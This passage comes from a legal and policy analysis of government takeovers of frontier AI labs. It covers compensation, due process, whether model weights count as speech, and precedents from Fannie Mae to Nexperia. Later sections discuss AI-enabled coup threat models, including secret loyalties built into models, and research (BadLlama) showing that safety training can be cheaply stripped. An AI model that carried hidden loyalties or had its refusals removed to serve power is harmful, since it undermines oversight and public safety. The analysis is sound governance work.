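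In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court approved both awards and held by five votes to four that the owners might be owed more. The seizure had also deprived them of the use of their customer relationships, so the government had to pay whatever that use would have been worth to a buyer for that period. The dissenters objected that the army had washed only its own laundry and never used the customer lists. The majority relied on the older principle that "the question is what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained".

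Expert witnesses had valued the laundry's physical property at about $430,000 to $650,000, so the yearly rent was roughly 11 to 16 per cent of its value. If a court applied the same percentages to a debt-free AI lab worth $200 billion, a conservator who ran it for 180 days would owe about $11 billion to $16 billion.

This is only a rough guide, because rent also has to cover normal depreciation, and a frontier model loses value much faster than a washing machine. If $40 billion of the lab's value lay in its current models and half of that disappeared in 180 days, the rent might have to be about $20 billion higher. But if a court followed the four justices in the coal case, the government would keep the lab's profits and could use them to pay part of the bill.

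| What the government does to the $200 billion lab | Closest precedent | Possible payment to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Orders it to switch off a model for 180 days | Gold mines | Nothing |
| Runs it for 180 days, then returns it | Laundry | $11 billion to $16 billion, or more if its models age quickly |
| Takes it permanently | An ordinary purchase | About $200 billion |
| Takes it over under a licence that the courts accept | Banks | Whatever is left after the receiver has paid creditors |

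The government would owe less compensation in a real emergency. The shareholders of a hopelessly insolvent lab would have little left to lose, and nobody would pay much for a model that was too dangerous to run legally. Compensation would be highest if a control failure led the government to take over a profitable lab with valuable, well-behaved models. Existing law also applies least to these labs.

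Lawyers would argue about which losses came from the takeover. Suppose a conservator switched off a dangerous model and half the customers left. The owners would cite Kimball Laundry (1949), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for customers a laundry lost while the Army ran it. The government would reply that it owed nothing for those customers because it could have ordered the shutdown without taking over the lab. It would cite Central Eureka (1958), in which the Court denied compensation to gold mines that the government had ordered to close but had not taken over. Officials could strengthen that argument by issuing the shutdown order before the takeover, with its own written reasons.

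### Taking control before a hearing

Due process normally gives people notice and a chance to object before the government takes their property, but banks are an exception. On 20 May 1946 federal officials put a conservator in charge of the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without warning. They accused its managers of falsifying records and a director of unlawfully removing a $50,000 cheque while examiners were in the building. The managers said the officials had acted out of malice.

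In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed regulators to seize a savings institution before holding a hearing. It called this a "drastic procedure" but reasoned that such an institution cannot keep its customers' confidence during a public investigation, and that regulators had long seized banks first and heard objections afterwards. The managers could still demand an administrative hearing after the seizure. The Court also held that an association that had accepted a federal charter could not keep the charter while attacking one of its main conditions.

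The government would have good reason to take over an AI lab without notice, even though a lab has no depositors who might panic. Someone warned of a takeover could copy the weights before the hearing, and no ruling could reverse that. The alleged removal of the cheque during an examination shows that the problem is not new.

The need to secure the weights quickly justifies a freeze much better than a receivership. Once officials have secured them, they can usually wait a few days while a judge hears both sides. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have generally weighed what the owner stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, and how much a fuller hearing would burden the government. The owner's loss from a seven-day freeze is limited, but it is very large in a takeover that could drive away the research team, where the risk of a mistake is also higher than in banking. A law that allowed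 months of government control before any hearing would be at serious risk of being struck down.

No one has tested the Dodd-Frank Act's 24-hour court review in a real takeover, so it is unclear how much haste judges will accept. In *State National Bank of Big Spring v. Lew*, a group of states argued that the limits on court review violated due process. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2015 that the states could not bring the challenge because any harm to them was still speculative. The procedure has survived mainly because no one has used it, so its survival is weak evidence that a similar AI law would hold up in court.

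Mark and Scher consider due process concerns "negligible" for a system of approving models before release, as long as the law makes clear what a lab is entitled to and when. That is reasonable for a company waiting for permission to sell a new product, but it doesn't settle what process officials owe a company before replacing its board.

### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from restricting speech, and courts have sometimes applied it to software. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. A federal trial court found that the program's source code was protected speech. In Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court limited that protection to code that people write to communicate with one another and did not extend it to object code, the version that only instructs a machine.

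Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind an AI model but not its weights. Researchers read and discuss algorithms, but nobody can get an idea from reading billions of learned numbers. If they are right, a receiver could lock up the weights without restricting anyone's speech, but could not freely stop the lab's researchers from publishing their methods. The Bernstein case is a weak basis for this distinction because it is not binding and software's status under the First Amendment remains unsettled.

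The case for protecting weights as expression is that training turns a developer's decisions into weights, including decisions about what its model should refuse, which sources it should trust and how it should discuss politics. Rozenshtein explains that if these are editorial choices, forcing a developer to change them could compel it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection should go. The comparison with an editor is also less convincing for an AI model, because the model writes sentences its developer has never seen.

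Whether a takeover survives in court may depend more on what the receiver does than on whether weights count as speech. A receiver who shuts down agents because they are breaking into hospitals is responding to their conduct. Control over a model's answers would be much harder to defend. If the receiver retrained the model to praise the president, both the lab and its users would have strong objections. People who use AI to write have speech rights of their own, as Mark and Scher note.

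The owners could also argue that officials had seized the lab to punish its opinions, even if the court did not treat model weights as speech. This argument helped Anthropic win its California case against the Pentagon. A takeover soon after the lab's chief executive had criticised the president would raise the same suspicion, even if there were a valid safety reason. The government would have a better defence if takeovers followed clear triggers that applied equally to every licensed lab.

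### What a law would need in order to stand

Congress would have to write the grounds for a takeover with unusual care. The law in *Fahey v. Mallonee* gave regulators little guidance on when to appoint a conservator, but the Supreme Court accepted this because regulators and courts had long experience of when to take over a bank. They have no comparable experience with AI, so a vague law that let an agency seize any lab it considered "unsafe" would invite a challenge. Some of the grounds in the *Fahey* regulations would work for AI, such as refusing an inspection or disobeying a lawful order.

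The law should also say where any compensation would come from. In the steel case, the Court did not leave the companies to sue for damages later, because it doubted they could recover money for an unlawful seizure and their losses would have been hard to calculate. The Federal Circuit has since confirmed that owners cannot bring a takings claim over a seizure that Congress never authorised. If Congress did authorise the takeover and owners could sue for payment, a judge would have less reason to stop it. The government might lose the argument about the licence and owe $15 billion, but it would probably keep control of the lab for as long as it needed.

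The law could provide more compensation than the Constitution requires when officials make a mistake. Suppose a lab had to close for six days because examiners mistook a backup for a theft. A fixed payment for each day of closure would be cheap compared with years of litigation, and it would give officials a reason to check their evidence. The payment should not be so large that officials hesitate to act in a real emergency.

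No court has decided whether the government would be taking property if it returned an AI lab but kept a copy of the model weights. The army no longer had the laundry after returning it, but a conservator could return a lab and still have its best model. The owners would get back everything except their right to keep the model from others, which the U.S. Supreme Court has called central to a trade secret. Keeping a copy could therefore count as a permanent taking, even if the takeover was temporary. A law could require the government to delete its copies, but the lab would have no reliable way to verify that it had.

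## What happened when governments took control of other companies?

In September 2008, the US government put the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called it a "time out" while Congress decided what to do with them. Congress has not decided, and the government still controls both. Their case matters for AI because the law that authorized the conservatorships copies much of the law on bank receivership, as an AI law probably would. The closest case involving a technology company is Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner lost control of it in 2025.

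### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

The two companies buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and promise to pay investors even if borrowers default. They don't lend to home buyers themselves. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of mortgages, close to half the US total, and house prices were falling.

In July 2008 Congress created a new regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and let it appoint itself conservator or receiver. Less than six weeks later, and eight days before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, the agency became conservator of both companies. In August it had still classed them as adequately capitalised, so a trigger based on capital ratios would not have led to the takeover. The two boards consented after officials made clear that they would act anyway.

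The Treasury promised to cover the companies' losses. In return it received preferred shares that paid 10 per cent a year, and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of each company's common stock for almost nothing. The companies eventually drew $191 billion.

In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury changed the terms so that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would pay the Treasury nearly all their profits, instead of a fixed 10 per cent a year on the money it had put in. If the Treasury had put in $190 billion, for example, the companies would owe $19 billion a year under the old terms. If they earned only $15 billion, they would have to borrow the other $4 billion from the Treasury, which would increase the next year's payment. If they earned $50 billion, they would keep $31 billion. Under the new terms they would pay $15 billion in the first case and $50 billion in the second, and would never build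 up any capital.

Officials defended the sweep as a way to stop this circular borrowing, but shareholders pointed out that both companies had just returned to profit. From 2013 to 2016 the companies paid the Treasury about $200 billion, none of which counted as repayment. That was at least $124 billion more than they would have owed under the old terms.

### *Collins v. Yellen*

The shareholders sued, arguing that a conservator is supposed to preserve a company, so the FHFA had no power to give its profits away. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Like bank law, the 2008 law bars courts from interfering with a conservator that stays within its powers. It also lets the conservator act in the best interests of the company "or the Agency", which the Court read to mean that the FHFA could put the public's interests ahead of the company's.

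Anyone drafting an AI law has reason to be wary of that wording. If a conservator may serve its own agency's interests, the owners can lose most of a company's value while the conservator is supposedly rehabilitating the company.

The shareholders did win their constitutional argument. The 2008 law let the president dismiss the FHFA's director only for good cause, and the Court held that this violated the separation of powers. The shareholders had sued to restrain the conservator, but the ruling left the sweep in place and gave the White House more control over the agency by letting the president replace its director at will. President Biden did so the same day.

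In 2023 shareholders won a narrower claim. A jury found that the sweep had breached an implied promise of fair dealing and awarded them $612 million, a tiny fraction of what the companies had paid.

### Why the conservatorship has not ended

The Treasury stopped collecting the profits in 2019, after receiving $301 billion. The companies can now keep what they earn, but each dollar they keep adds a dollar to the Treasury's claim on them. At the end of 2024 they had roughly $150 billion of capital, and the Treasury's claim was about $340 billion. Keeping more profits cannot close that gap, so nothing will be left for the other shareholders unless the Treasury gives up part of its claim.

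Releasing the companies would also raise awkward questions about mortgage rates and about whether the government would still support them in a crisis. Keeping them under government control requires no decision, because the law sets no deadline.

President Trump said in June 2026 that he was still considering a public share offering for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, according to Wolak (2026) in *Trump says Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac IPO still on the table*. Pascus (2026) reports in *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae and Freddie* that the effort to privatize them had collapsed by November.

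### The director's conduct since 2025

Bill Pulte became director of the FHFA in March 2025, which put him in charge of regulating Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and running their conservatorship. Within days he dismissed 14 of their directors and made himself chair of both boards. The conservator already held the boards' powers, so this changed less legally than it might seem, but it removed people who might have questioned his decisions or at least recorded their objections in the minutes.

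Pulte also sent the Justice Department criminal referrals based on mortgage records. In most of them, he accused someone of falsely claiming a property as their main home, which can get a borrower a lower interest rate. The people he referred in 2025 included Letitia James, New York's attorney general, Senator Adam Schiff, Representative Eric Swalwell and Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. All four denied wrongdoing. James had sued Trump for fraud, and Schiff and Swalwell had helped prosecute his impeachments. Cook was a Biden appointee to the Fed's board, which Trump was pressing to cut interest rates.

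Trump cited the referral when he tried to fire Cook, but lower courts kept her in office while she sued. A grand jury indicted James in October 2025. A judge dismissed the case the next month because the prosecutor's appointment was unlawful, and two more grand juries declined to indict her.

In his defence, Pulte says that mortgage fraud threatens the companies he is responsible for, that his agency acts on tips, and that he would refer a Republican on the same evidence. He has declined to identify his sources. A conservator who finds signs of fraud against a company ought to report them, but that does not explain why so many of the people named in public were the president's opponents. To settle that, an outsider would need to know how many similar files the agency saw and did not refer.

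Two bodies that might find out are the agency's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. Reuters reported that the administration removed the acting inspector general in November 2025. The Government Accountability Office opened an inquiry the following month.

Pulte's role has since grown. In June 2026 the FHFA asked Congress to expand its limited enforcement and referral powers (Sinnock, 2026, *FHFA requests power to pursue fraud more directly*). Trump also chose Pulte as acting director of national intelligence from 30 June. Analysts expected the second job to delay privatisation further (Martinez, 2026, *Fannie, Freddie shares dip as Pulte's added role raises questions*). In August the administration dismissed a dozen Fannie Mae officials. An official said that AI could now do some of their jobs (National Mortgage News,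 2026, *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae*).

An AI lab's conservator could access far more revealing records than mortgage applications, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. An AI law could let the conservator search customers' conversations only to run the service, and require investigators to seek a judge's permission for any other search.

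### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers and electronics companies buy in enormous numbers. It was once part of Philips, and the Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Its factories in Germany and Britain make silicon wafers, and its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips and package them.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used the 1952 Goods Availability Act to intervene in Nexperia. The government had concluded that the company's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving money, technology and equipment to a foreign company he controlled. According to *Government intervention*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the order barred Nexperia for up to a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel. The minister could block or reverse harmful decisions,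 but ordinary production was to continue.

Karremans insisted in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that this was not a takeover and that the state was acting only as a supervisor. That is a fair description of the order, but a court imposed a takeover the next day.

On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, to investigate the company. According to CMS, another law firm, the court acted the same day. It suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote, and put an administrator in charge of all the shares but one, which Wingtech's subsidiary kept so that it could attend shareholder meetings and see company information. Just Auto reported that Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, arguing that the judges had decided in one day without hearing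 its side.

China responded on 4 October by requiring export licences for chips from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Customers ran short of chips, and some had to stop production. Beijing lifted the block after Trump met President Xi Jinping in late October, according to The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia*. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, which the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) calls a "constructive step". Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

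The suspension did not give Wingtech its company back. Calatayud and Kirby (2025) corrected the first version of *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, which implied that it had. The minister's order lasted seven weeks, while the court's measures have lasted fourteen months. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the opposition politician Laurens Dassen pointed out that Karremans had suspended the order less than a week after telling the Guardian that he "would do it all again".

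In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia and kept its measures in place. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and that the minister's order played no part in the decision. This separation probably helps explain why the court's measures outlasted the government's, since an independent court is harder to bargain with than a minister, who can withdraw an order in exchange for export licences.

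### What the Dutch court could not control

The court's orders were not effective in China. After the court acted, Nexperia's Chinese business came into dispute with the rest of the company, and the two now operate separately. The headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant. The court-appointed officials blame Wingtech and the local managers for the split, while Nexperia China describes it as self-defence. The Chinese business found local suppliers and says it shipped more than 40 billion chips in eleven months, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), an article on a Chinese state website.

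The dispute has since led to competing lawsuits. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in Dongguan, in southern China, for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control over Nexperia. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that the Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company. Nexperia then sued Wingtech, its parent company, for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

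On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million for disobeying. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials may now ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials had already proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny attempting expropriation and say they are not preparing a majority sale. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

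So far the takeover has kept Nexperia's European production going. Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026) reports that the company's revenue grew again in the third quarter of 2026. Nexperia has also had help from a $60 million loan from a Dutch state-backed lender, according to Techzine's *Nexperia denies that it intends to harm Wingtech shareholders*. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs in Nexperia Control* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026 and that its shares have lost more than 70 per cent of their value this year. Much of the fall in revenue may be because Wingtech no longer counts Nexperia's sales as its own.

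An AI lab could split more easily than Nexperia did. Nexperia's Chinese plant needed most of a year to replace its European wafers, but a lab's foreign subsidiary with a copy of the weights and its own rented chips could keep operating on the day of the takeover. A receiver would need the help of foreign governments before the takeover, or would have to ensure that no full copy of the weights was abroad.

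### Gazprom Germania

Gazprom Germania was the German subsidiary of the Russian gas company Gazprom, and its group owned Germany's largest gas storage facility. On 1 April 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it had given up the business. The new owner was obscure and had ordered the company into liquidation without the approval that German law required. On 4 April, the economy ministry made Germany's energy regulator the company's trustee, with full voting rights, until the end of September.

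The trustee kept gas flowing to German customers. In May Russia imposed sanctions on the group and cut off its supplies, so the company had to buy gas elsewhere at much higher prices. A state bank lent it billions of euros, and the government extended the trusteeship under a different law. In November the government reduced the old owner's capital to zero and nationalised the company, now called SEFE. European state-aid rules require Germany to cut its stake to just over 25 per cent by the end of 2028.

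Officials seem to have cared more about securing gas supplies than about owning a gas company. But the state had paid to keep the business alive and could not return it to a hostile owner, so taking ownership was the obvious next step. A conservator who had to pay a failed lab's compute bills could end up in the same position.

### Anbang

The Chinese insurer Anbang borrowed heavily from its customers by selling them short-term investment policies, and spent the money on assets such as New York's Waldorf Astoria hotel. In February 2018 China's insurance regulator took control of the group, saying that illegal conduct threatened Anbang's ability to pay policyholders. Prosecutors charged its chairman, Wu Xiaohui, with fraud and embezzlement, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

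Chinese law allowed the takeover to last two years at most, and the regulator ended it on time in February 2020. The regulator said Anbang had by then paid out 1.5 trillion yuan on its short-term policies without a default. An industry rescue fund under state control had put in 60.8 billion yuan and held about 98 per cent of the group, and the business did not go back to its shareholders. Officials had moved the healthy parts into a new insurer, Dajia, which the fund also controlled. The fund tried and failed to sell Dajia in 2021.

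### Danone in Russia

The French food company Danone was already trying to sell its Russian dairy business when President Putin put the business under "temporary management" in July 2023. He used an April 2023 decree that allowed the state to take control of assets from "unfriendly" countries. Danone had not failed financially, and the decree did not require the government to show any wrongdoing by the company. The new head of the business was Yakub Zakriev, a Chechen official widely reported to be a nephew of Chechnya's leader, Ramzan Kadyrov.

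Putin lifted the temporary management in March 2024, which formally gave Danone its shares back. Two months later Danone completed its exit by selling the business to a Russian company for a reported 17.7 billion roubles (roughly $190 million), well below the business's estimated value. The takeover looks more like a way to decide who would buy the business, and at how low a price, than a rescue.

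### Does temporary control end?

| | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Nexperia | Gazprom Germania | Anbang | Danone in Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal trigger** | Consent of both boards | Threat to supplies (minister); doubts about management (court) | Unapproved change of owner | Illegal conduct that threatened solvency | Owner from an "unfriendly" country |
| **Who decided** | Regulator | Minister, then court | Economy ministry | Regulator | President |
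| **What they controlled** | All powers of directors and shareholders | Minister: a veto. Court: management and nearly all votes | Management and all votes | The whole group | The owner's shares |
| **Court review** | Very limited | Court imposed the main measures; litigation continues | Only afterwards | No court approval needed | No court approval needed |
| **Duration** | 18 years so far | Order: 7 weeks. Court measures: 14 months so far | 7 months | 2 years | 8 months |
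| **Exit** | None | None yet | State ownership | New state-controlled insurer | Sale to a Russian buyer |
| **Who gained** | Treasury and mortgage borrowers | European chip buyers, after early shortages | German gas customers | Policyholders | The Russian buyer |

The former owners have not returned to running the business in any of these cases. Formal control ended in three of them, two of which had a time limit from the start. But a deadline can end a legal status without ending the state's control. Germany changed the legal basis of its trusteeship and then bought the company. China let its takeover expire after moving the business elsewhere. For an AI lab, a deadline would protect the owners only if the law also specified what must happen on that date, such as returning the lab unless a court finds that the danger continues.

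By contrast, the government returned the Pewee coal mine and the Kimball laundry after seizing them in wartime. It had needed coal and clean uniforms, and it had no quarrel with the owners. At Nexperia, Gazprom Germania and Anbang, officials saw the owner or the boss as the problem. By that logic, a lab seized over a safety failure might go back to its owners once engineers had repaired the system, but after a control failure the government would have little reason to let the founders return.

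This pattern is plausible, but five cases cannot establish it. Even in a random sample of five takeovers, finding that no owner regained control would be statistically compatible with a true return rate of up to about 45 per cent. These five are far from random, because takeovers that drag on or cause a diplomatic row get more attention than short ones that end quietly. Two of the five are unfinished. The cases also come from very different legal systems, so Danone's treatment in Russia is weak evidence of how an American court would supervise a conservator.

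US bank failures are a much larger sample, with different results. The FDIC handled 465 of them from 2008 to 2012, and most of the banks had a new private owner within days. Their old shareholders still lost nearly everything. Government control ended quickly because a buyer was usually ready, but a seized AI lab may not have an acceptable one.

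## Could the power itself be used to concentrate control over AI?

A takeover law would let the government take a frontier model away from founders who were using it to read legislators' private messages. But control of the model would then pass to the executive branch, which already commands the army, federal investigators and the tax authorities, and whose officials might also want to read those messages.

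*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, treats both groups as possible culprits. People who wanted to seize a country have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to do the paperwork, and the attempt failed if enough of them refused. AI systems that could do the same work would weaken this check. The report describes three conditions that would make a coup easier: AI systems might obey only the head of an institution, a developer might build in a secret loyalty that outsiders can't detect, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

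A takeover could help with secret loyalties, because a receiver's investigators might find any that the founders had installed. It could make the other two problems worse, because a receiver who answered to the president would get all the developer's passwords at once.

### How officials could abuse a takeover law

The most obvious abuse is a false trigger. At the rate in the earlier false-alarm example, an official looking for a pretext would get a new alarm roughly every five weeks. The official could pick a lab whose chief executive had criticised the president, call its explanation unconvincing, and ignore similar alarms at other labs. Every fact in the government's court papers could be true, so an outsider could detect the bias only by seeing the cases officials had chosen not to pursue. The same was true of the mortgage referrals by the director of the agency that acts as conservator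 for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

Threatening to take over a lab could achieve as much as doing it and leave far less evidence. An official might call the chief executive, say the agency was still deciding whether last month's incident met the legal test for receivership, and then ask why the lab's model refused to compile a list of people at a protest. The chief executive could lose the company, and rumours of a takeover could by themselves wreck its share price. If the lab quietly changed the model to comply, there would be no order for a judge to review and no report to Congress. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic became a court case only because the company refused to comply.

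Even a justified takeover could go wrong if the president chose a loyal receiver. The founders might have misused the model, and an honest judge might have approved their removal, but the receiver would still decide which customers got the best model and who could search the lab's records. Giving the president's party early access for its election campaign might look like an ordinary business decision.

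The receiver could also retrain the model to comply with requests its developer had trained it to refuse. Removing that training is much easier than building a model. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of one of Meta's smaller open models for less than $200, with little loss of ability. Retraining a frontier model would cost more, but a few willing engineers might be enough, so a threat by most researchers to resign would offer little protection. A model's refusal to help could one day matter as much as a soldier's refusal to fire, and retraining could remove it from every copy the government ran.

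Finally, the government might never give up control. A well-meaning conservator could repair the lab within six months, but by then several agencies would rely on the model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been in conservatorship for 18 years, and the government would be more tempted to keep a lab than a mortgage company. Members of Congress who trusted the current president with a frontier model would also have to trust every later president with it.

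### Are private owners any safer?

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both public ownership and looser forms of state control. He argues that even if the government only bought a stake in a lab, officials would end up deciding which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to develop. He expects this to damage competition, innovation and free speech, and prefers taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

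A three-month receivership would distort the market much less than permanent ownership, although during those months the receiver would make some of the choices Thierer worries about. His alternative is general regulations, which only work if a lab's managers obey them.

Spencer Ackerman takes the opposite view in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He considers the handful of people who control AI thoroughly untrustworthy. His best argument is that people outside the labs cannot tell whether those inside are building something that could cause human extinction or exaggerating its power to attract investors. This is a strong argument for inspections but a weaker one for nationalization, because a government lab could classify its work and tell the public even less.

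Schneier and Sanders, who would nationalise the labs if the markets rejected them, point out that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to be more responsible than the companies they feared. They think market pressure then turned both labs into the kind of company their founders had warned about. That is good evidence against relying on founders' intentions, but officials can also change their minds or be replaced.

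The plan would limit the concentration of control by separating the labs' research from their computing. The data centres could be put under local or regional ownership, so whoever controlled the researchers would not automatically control the machines. Congress would also oversee the research. But the plan would turn the labs into US government agencies, and Congress has limited power to keep an agency's leaders independent of the president.

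Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a more extreme case, in which Western countries merge all their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The merged project would have no Western rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and less commercial reason to sell its best systems. It would also work more closely with the US government than separate labs would. The article tentatively concludes that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses how uncertain this is. Merging might also reduce reckless competition between Western labs and make their models harder to steal.

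The article also points out that a single project could have plenty of checks and balances, but they would be matters of policy, which a government can reverse more easily than it can get rid of competing labs.

A receivership of one lab leaves its competitors in place, so it is much less dangerous than a merger. The danger grows if the receiver sells the lab to a rival or the government takes over a second lab. Congress could require a new law before the government can control more than one frontier lab at a time. This limit might seriously hamper officials if two labs became dangerous in the same week, but officials could still order the second lab to stop running its models.

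Others think Congress and the courts can make emergency powers safe enough. The Brennan Center's *Emergency Powers* argues that Congress should delegate these powers within a proper balance between the two branches, so that presidents have the tools for an emergency without "the tools to dismantle democracy". It considers that balance "dangerously skewed" at present. The legal record offers some support for relying on the courts, since judges ended the steel seizure and blocked the broadest measures against Anthropic within weeks. But officials who had copied a model could obey a court order to leave the lab and still keep the copy.

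### Who could dismiss the receiver?

A receiver whom the president can dismiss at any time will find it hard to refuse the president's requests. Congress used to protect the leaders of many agencies by letting the president remove them only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court made it much harder for Congress to provide that protection.

*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) began in March 2025, when President Trump fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but he cited none of these and told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection by six votes to three and overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*,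 the 1935 decision that had upheld it. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf.

The FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in the government's name. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's broader test, under which an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". Replacing a private company's board would almost certainly meet that test.

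An AI agency might argue that a receiver merely takes the place of the company's directors, who are private citizens. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in *Collins v. Yellen*, because the conservator's powers came from a special statute.

The majority in *Slaughter* reasonably argued that when the president controls an agency, voters know whom to blame for its mistakes. An AI receiver whom nobody could dismiss would also be dangerous, because an unelected person would control a frontier model. The three dissenting justices thought the decision upset more than a century of law and left too many questions open, including why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

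The FDIC's directors probably had little protection from removal even before *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Fixed Term and "For Cause" Removal Provisions* (2026) lists 16 federal boards whose members had explicit protection by law before the ruling, and the FDIC is not among them. K&L Gates' *Independent Agencies Quick Guide* (2025) describes the FDIC's protection as "not explicit". People had long understood that presidents would not remove members of boards like the FDIC's without a good reason, but a director who relied on that understanding after *Slaughter* would have a very weak case. *Scholars call Slaughter ruling 'Brexit moment' for U.S.* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that banking-law scholars expect the decision to politicise bank regulation further.

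Vacancies have weakened the FDIC's board as well. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. In July 2025 the board had only three members, all acting, according to Reg Report's *Three-member ‘acting’ FDIC Board makes sweeping proposals on rules for banks* (2025). One of them, Russell Vought, was also the White House budget director. American Banker's *2025 was a big year for a smaller FDIC* (2025) reported that the two minority-party seats would apparently stay empty. In a letter to the president, Senate Democrats (2026) listed the FDIC among many bipartisan bodies whose vacancies he had failed to fill.

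These vacancies matter because the Dodd-Frank takeover vote counts only the directors then serving. On a full board of five, a two-thirds majority takes four votes, so at least one would have to come from outside the president's party. On a board of three, two votes are enough. The president could therefore avoid needing a vote from outside the party by leaving a seat empty.

The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Supreme Court kept Lisa Cook in office as a governor while her lawsuit continued. The Court relied on the country's tradition of protecting central banking from political interference, and said the president must give a governor notice and a chance to respond before any removal. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) notes that the ruling is interim, so the president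 may still try to remove Cook through a proper process.

A new AI agency could not claim the same history. Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) suggests that the Federal Reserve may be the only exception. Congress could give the Federal Reserve the job of approving takeovers of AI developers, but this might backfire, because the more work it did unrelated to money, the weaker the historical argument for its own independence would become.

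A court-appointed receiver might be more independent. Federal judges hold their posts for life, and federal courts have appointed receivers for much of their history. The *Slaughter* decision left open whether some functions traditionally outside the executive branch might be exempt. But the Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling also raises doubts about court-appointed officials, so a president might be able to fire such a receiver.

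Congress could also create a separate inspector with no power to give orders. The Court contrasted the power to sue with "investigative and informative" powers, which may simply help Congress make laws. An inspector that kept copies of the labs' usage records and reported to Congress could therefore have a better claim to independence than the receiver. It might lose that advantage if the law also gave it a veto over takeovers. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law that let an official removable by Congress decide on spending cuts, because making those decisions was an executive job.

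### Would the proposed safeguards work?

The table shows how much each safeguard would limit the five kinds of abuse. The ratings are rough judgements, and they assume that officials obey court orders.

| Safeguard | False trigger | Threat | Loyal receiver | Retraining | No end | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by several bodies | Partly | No | No | No | No | Hours to days |
| Court order before seizure | Mostly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Hours |
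| Automatic expiry | No | No | Partly | No | Mostly | None at first |
| Growing majorities in Congress | No | No | Partly | No | Mostly | None at first |
| Custody without use or retraining | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Days for each repair |
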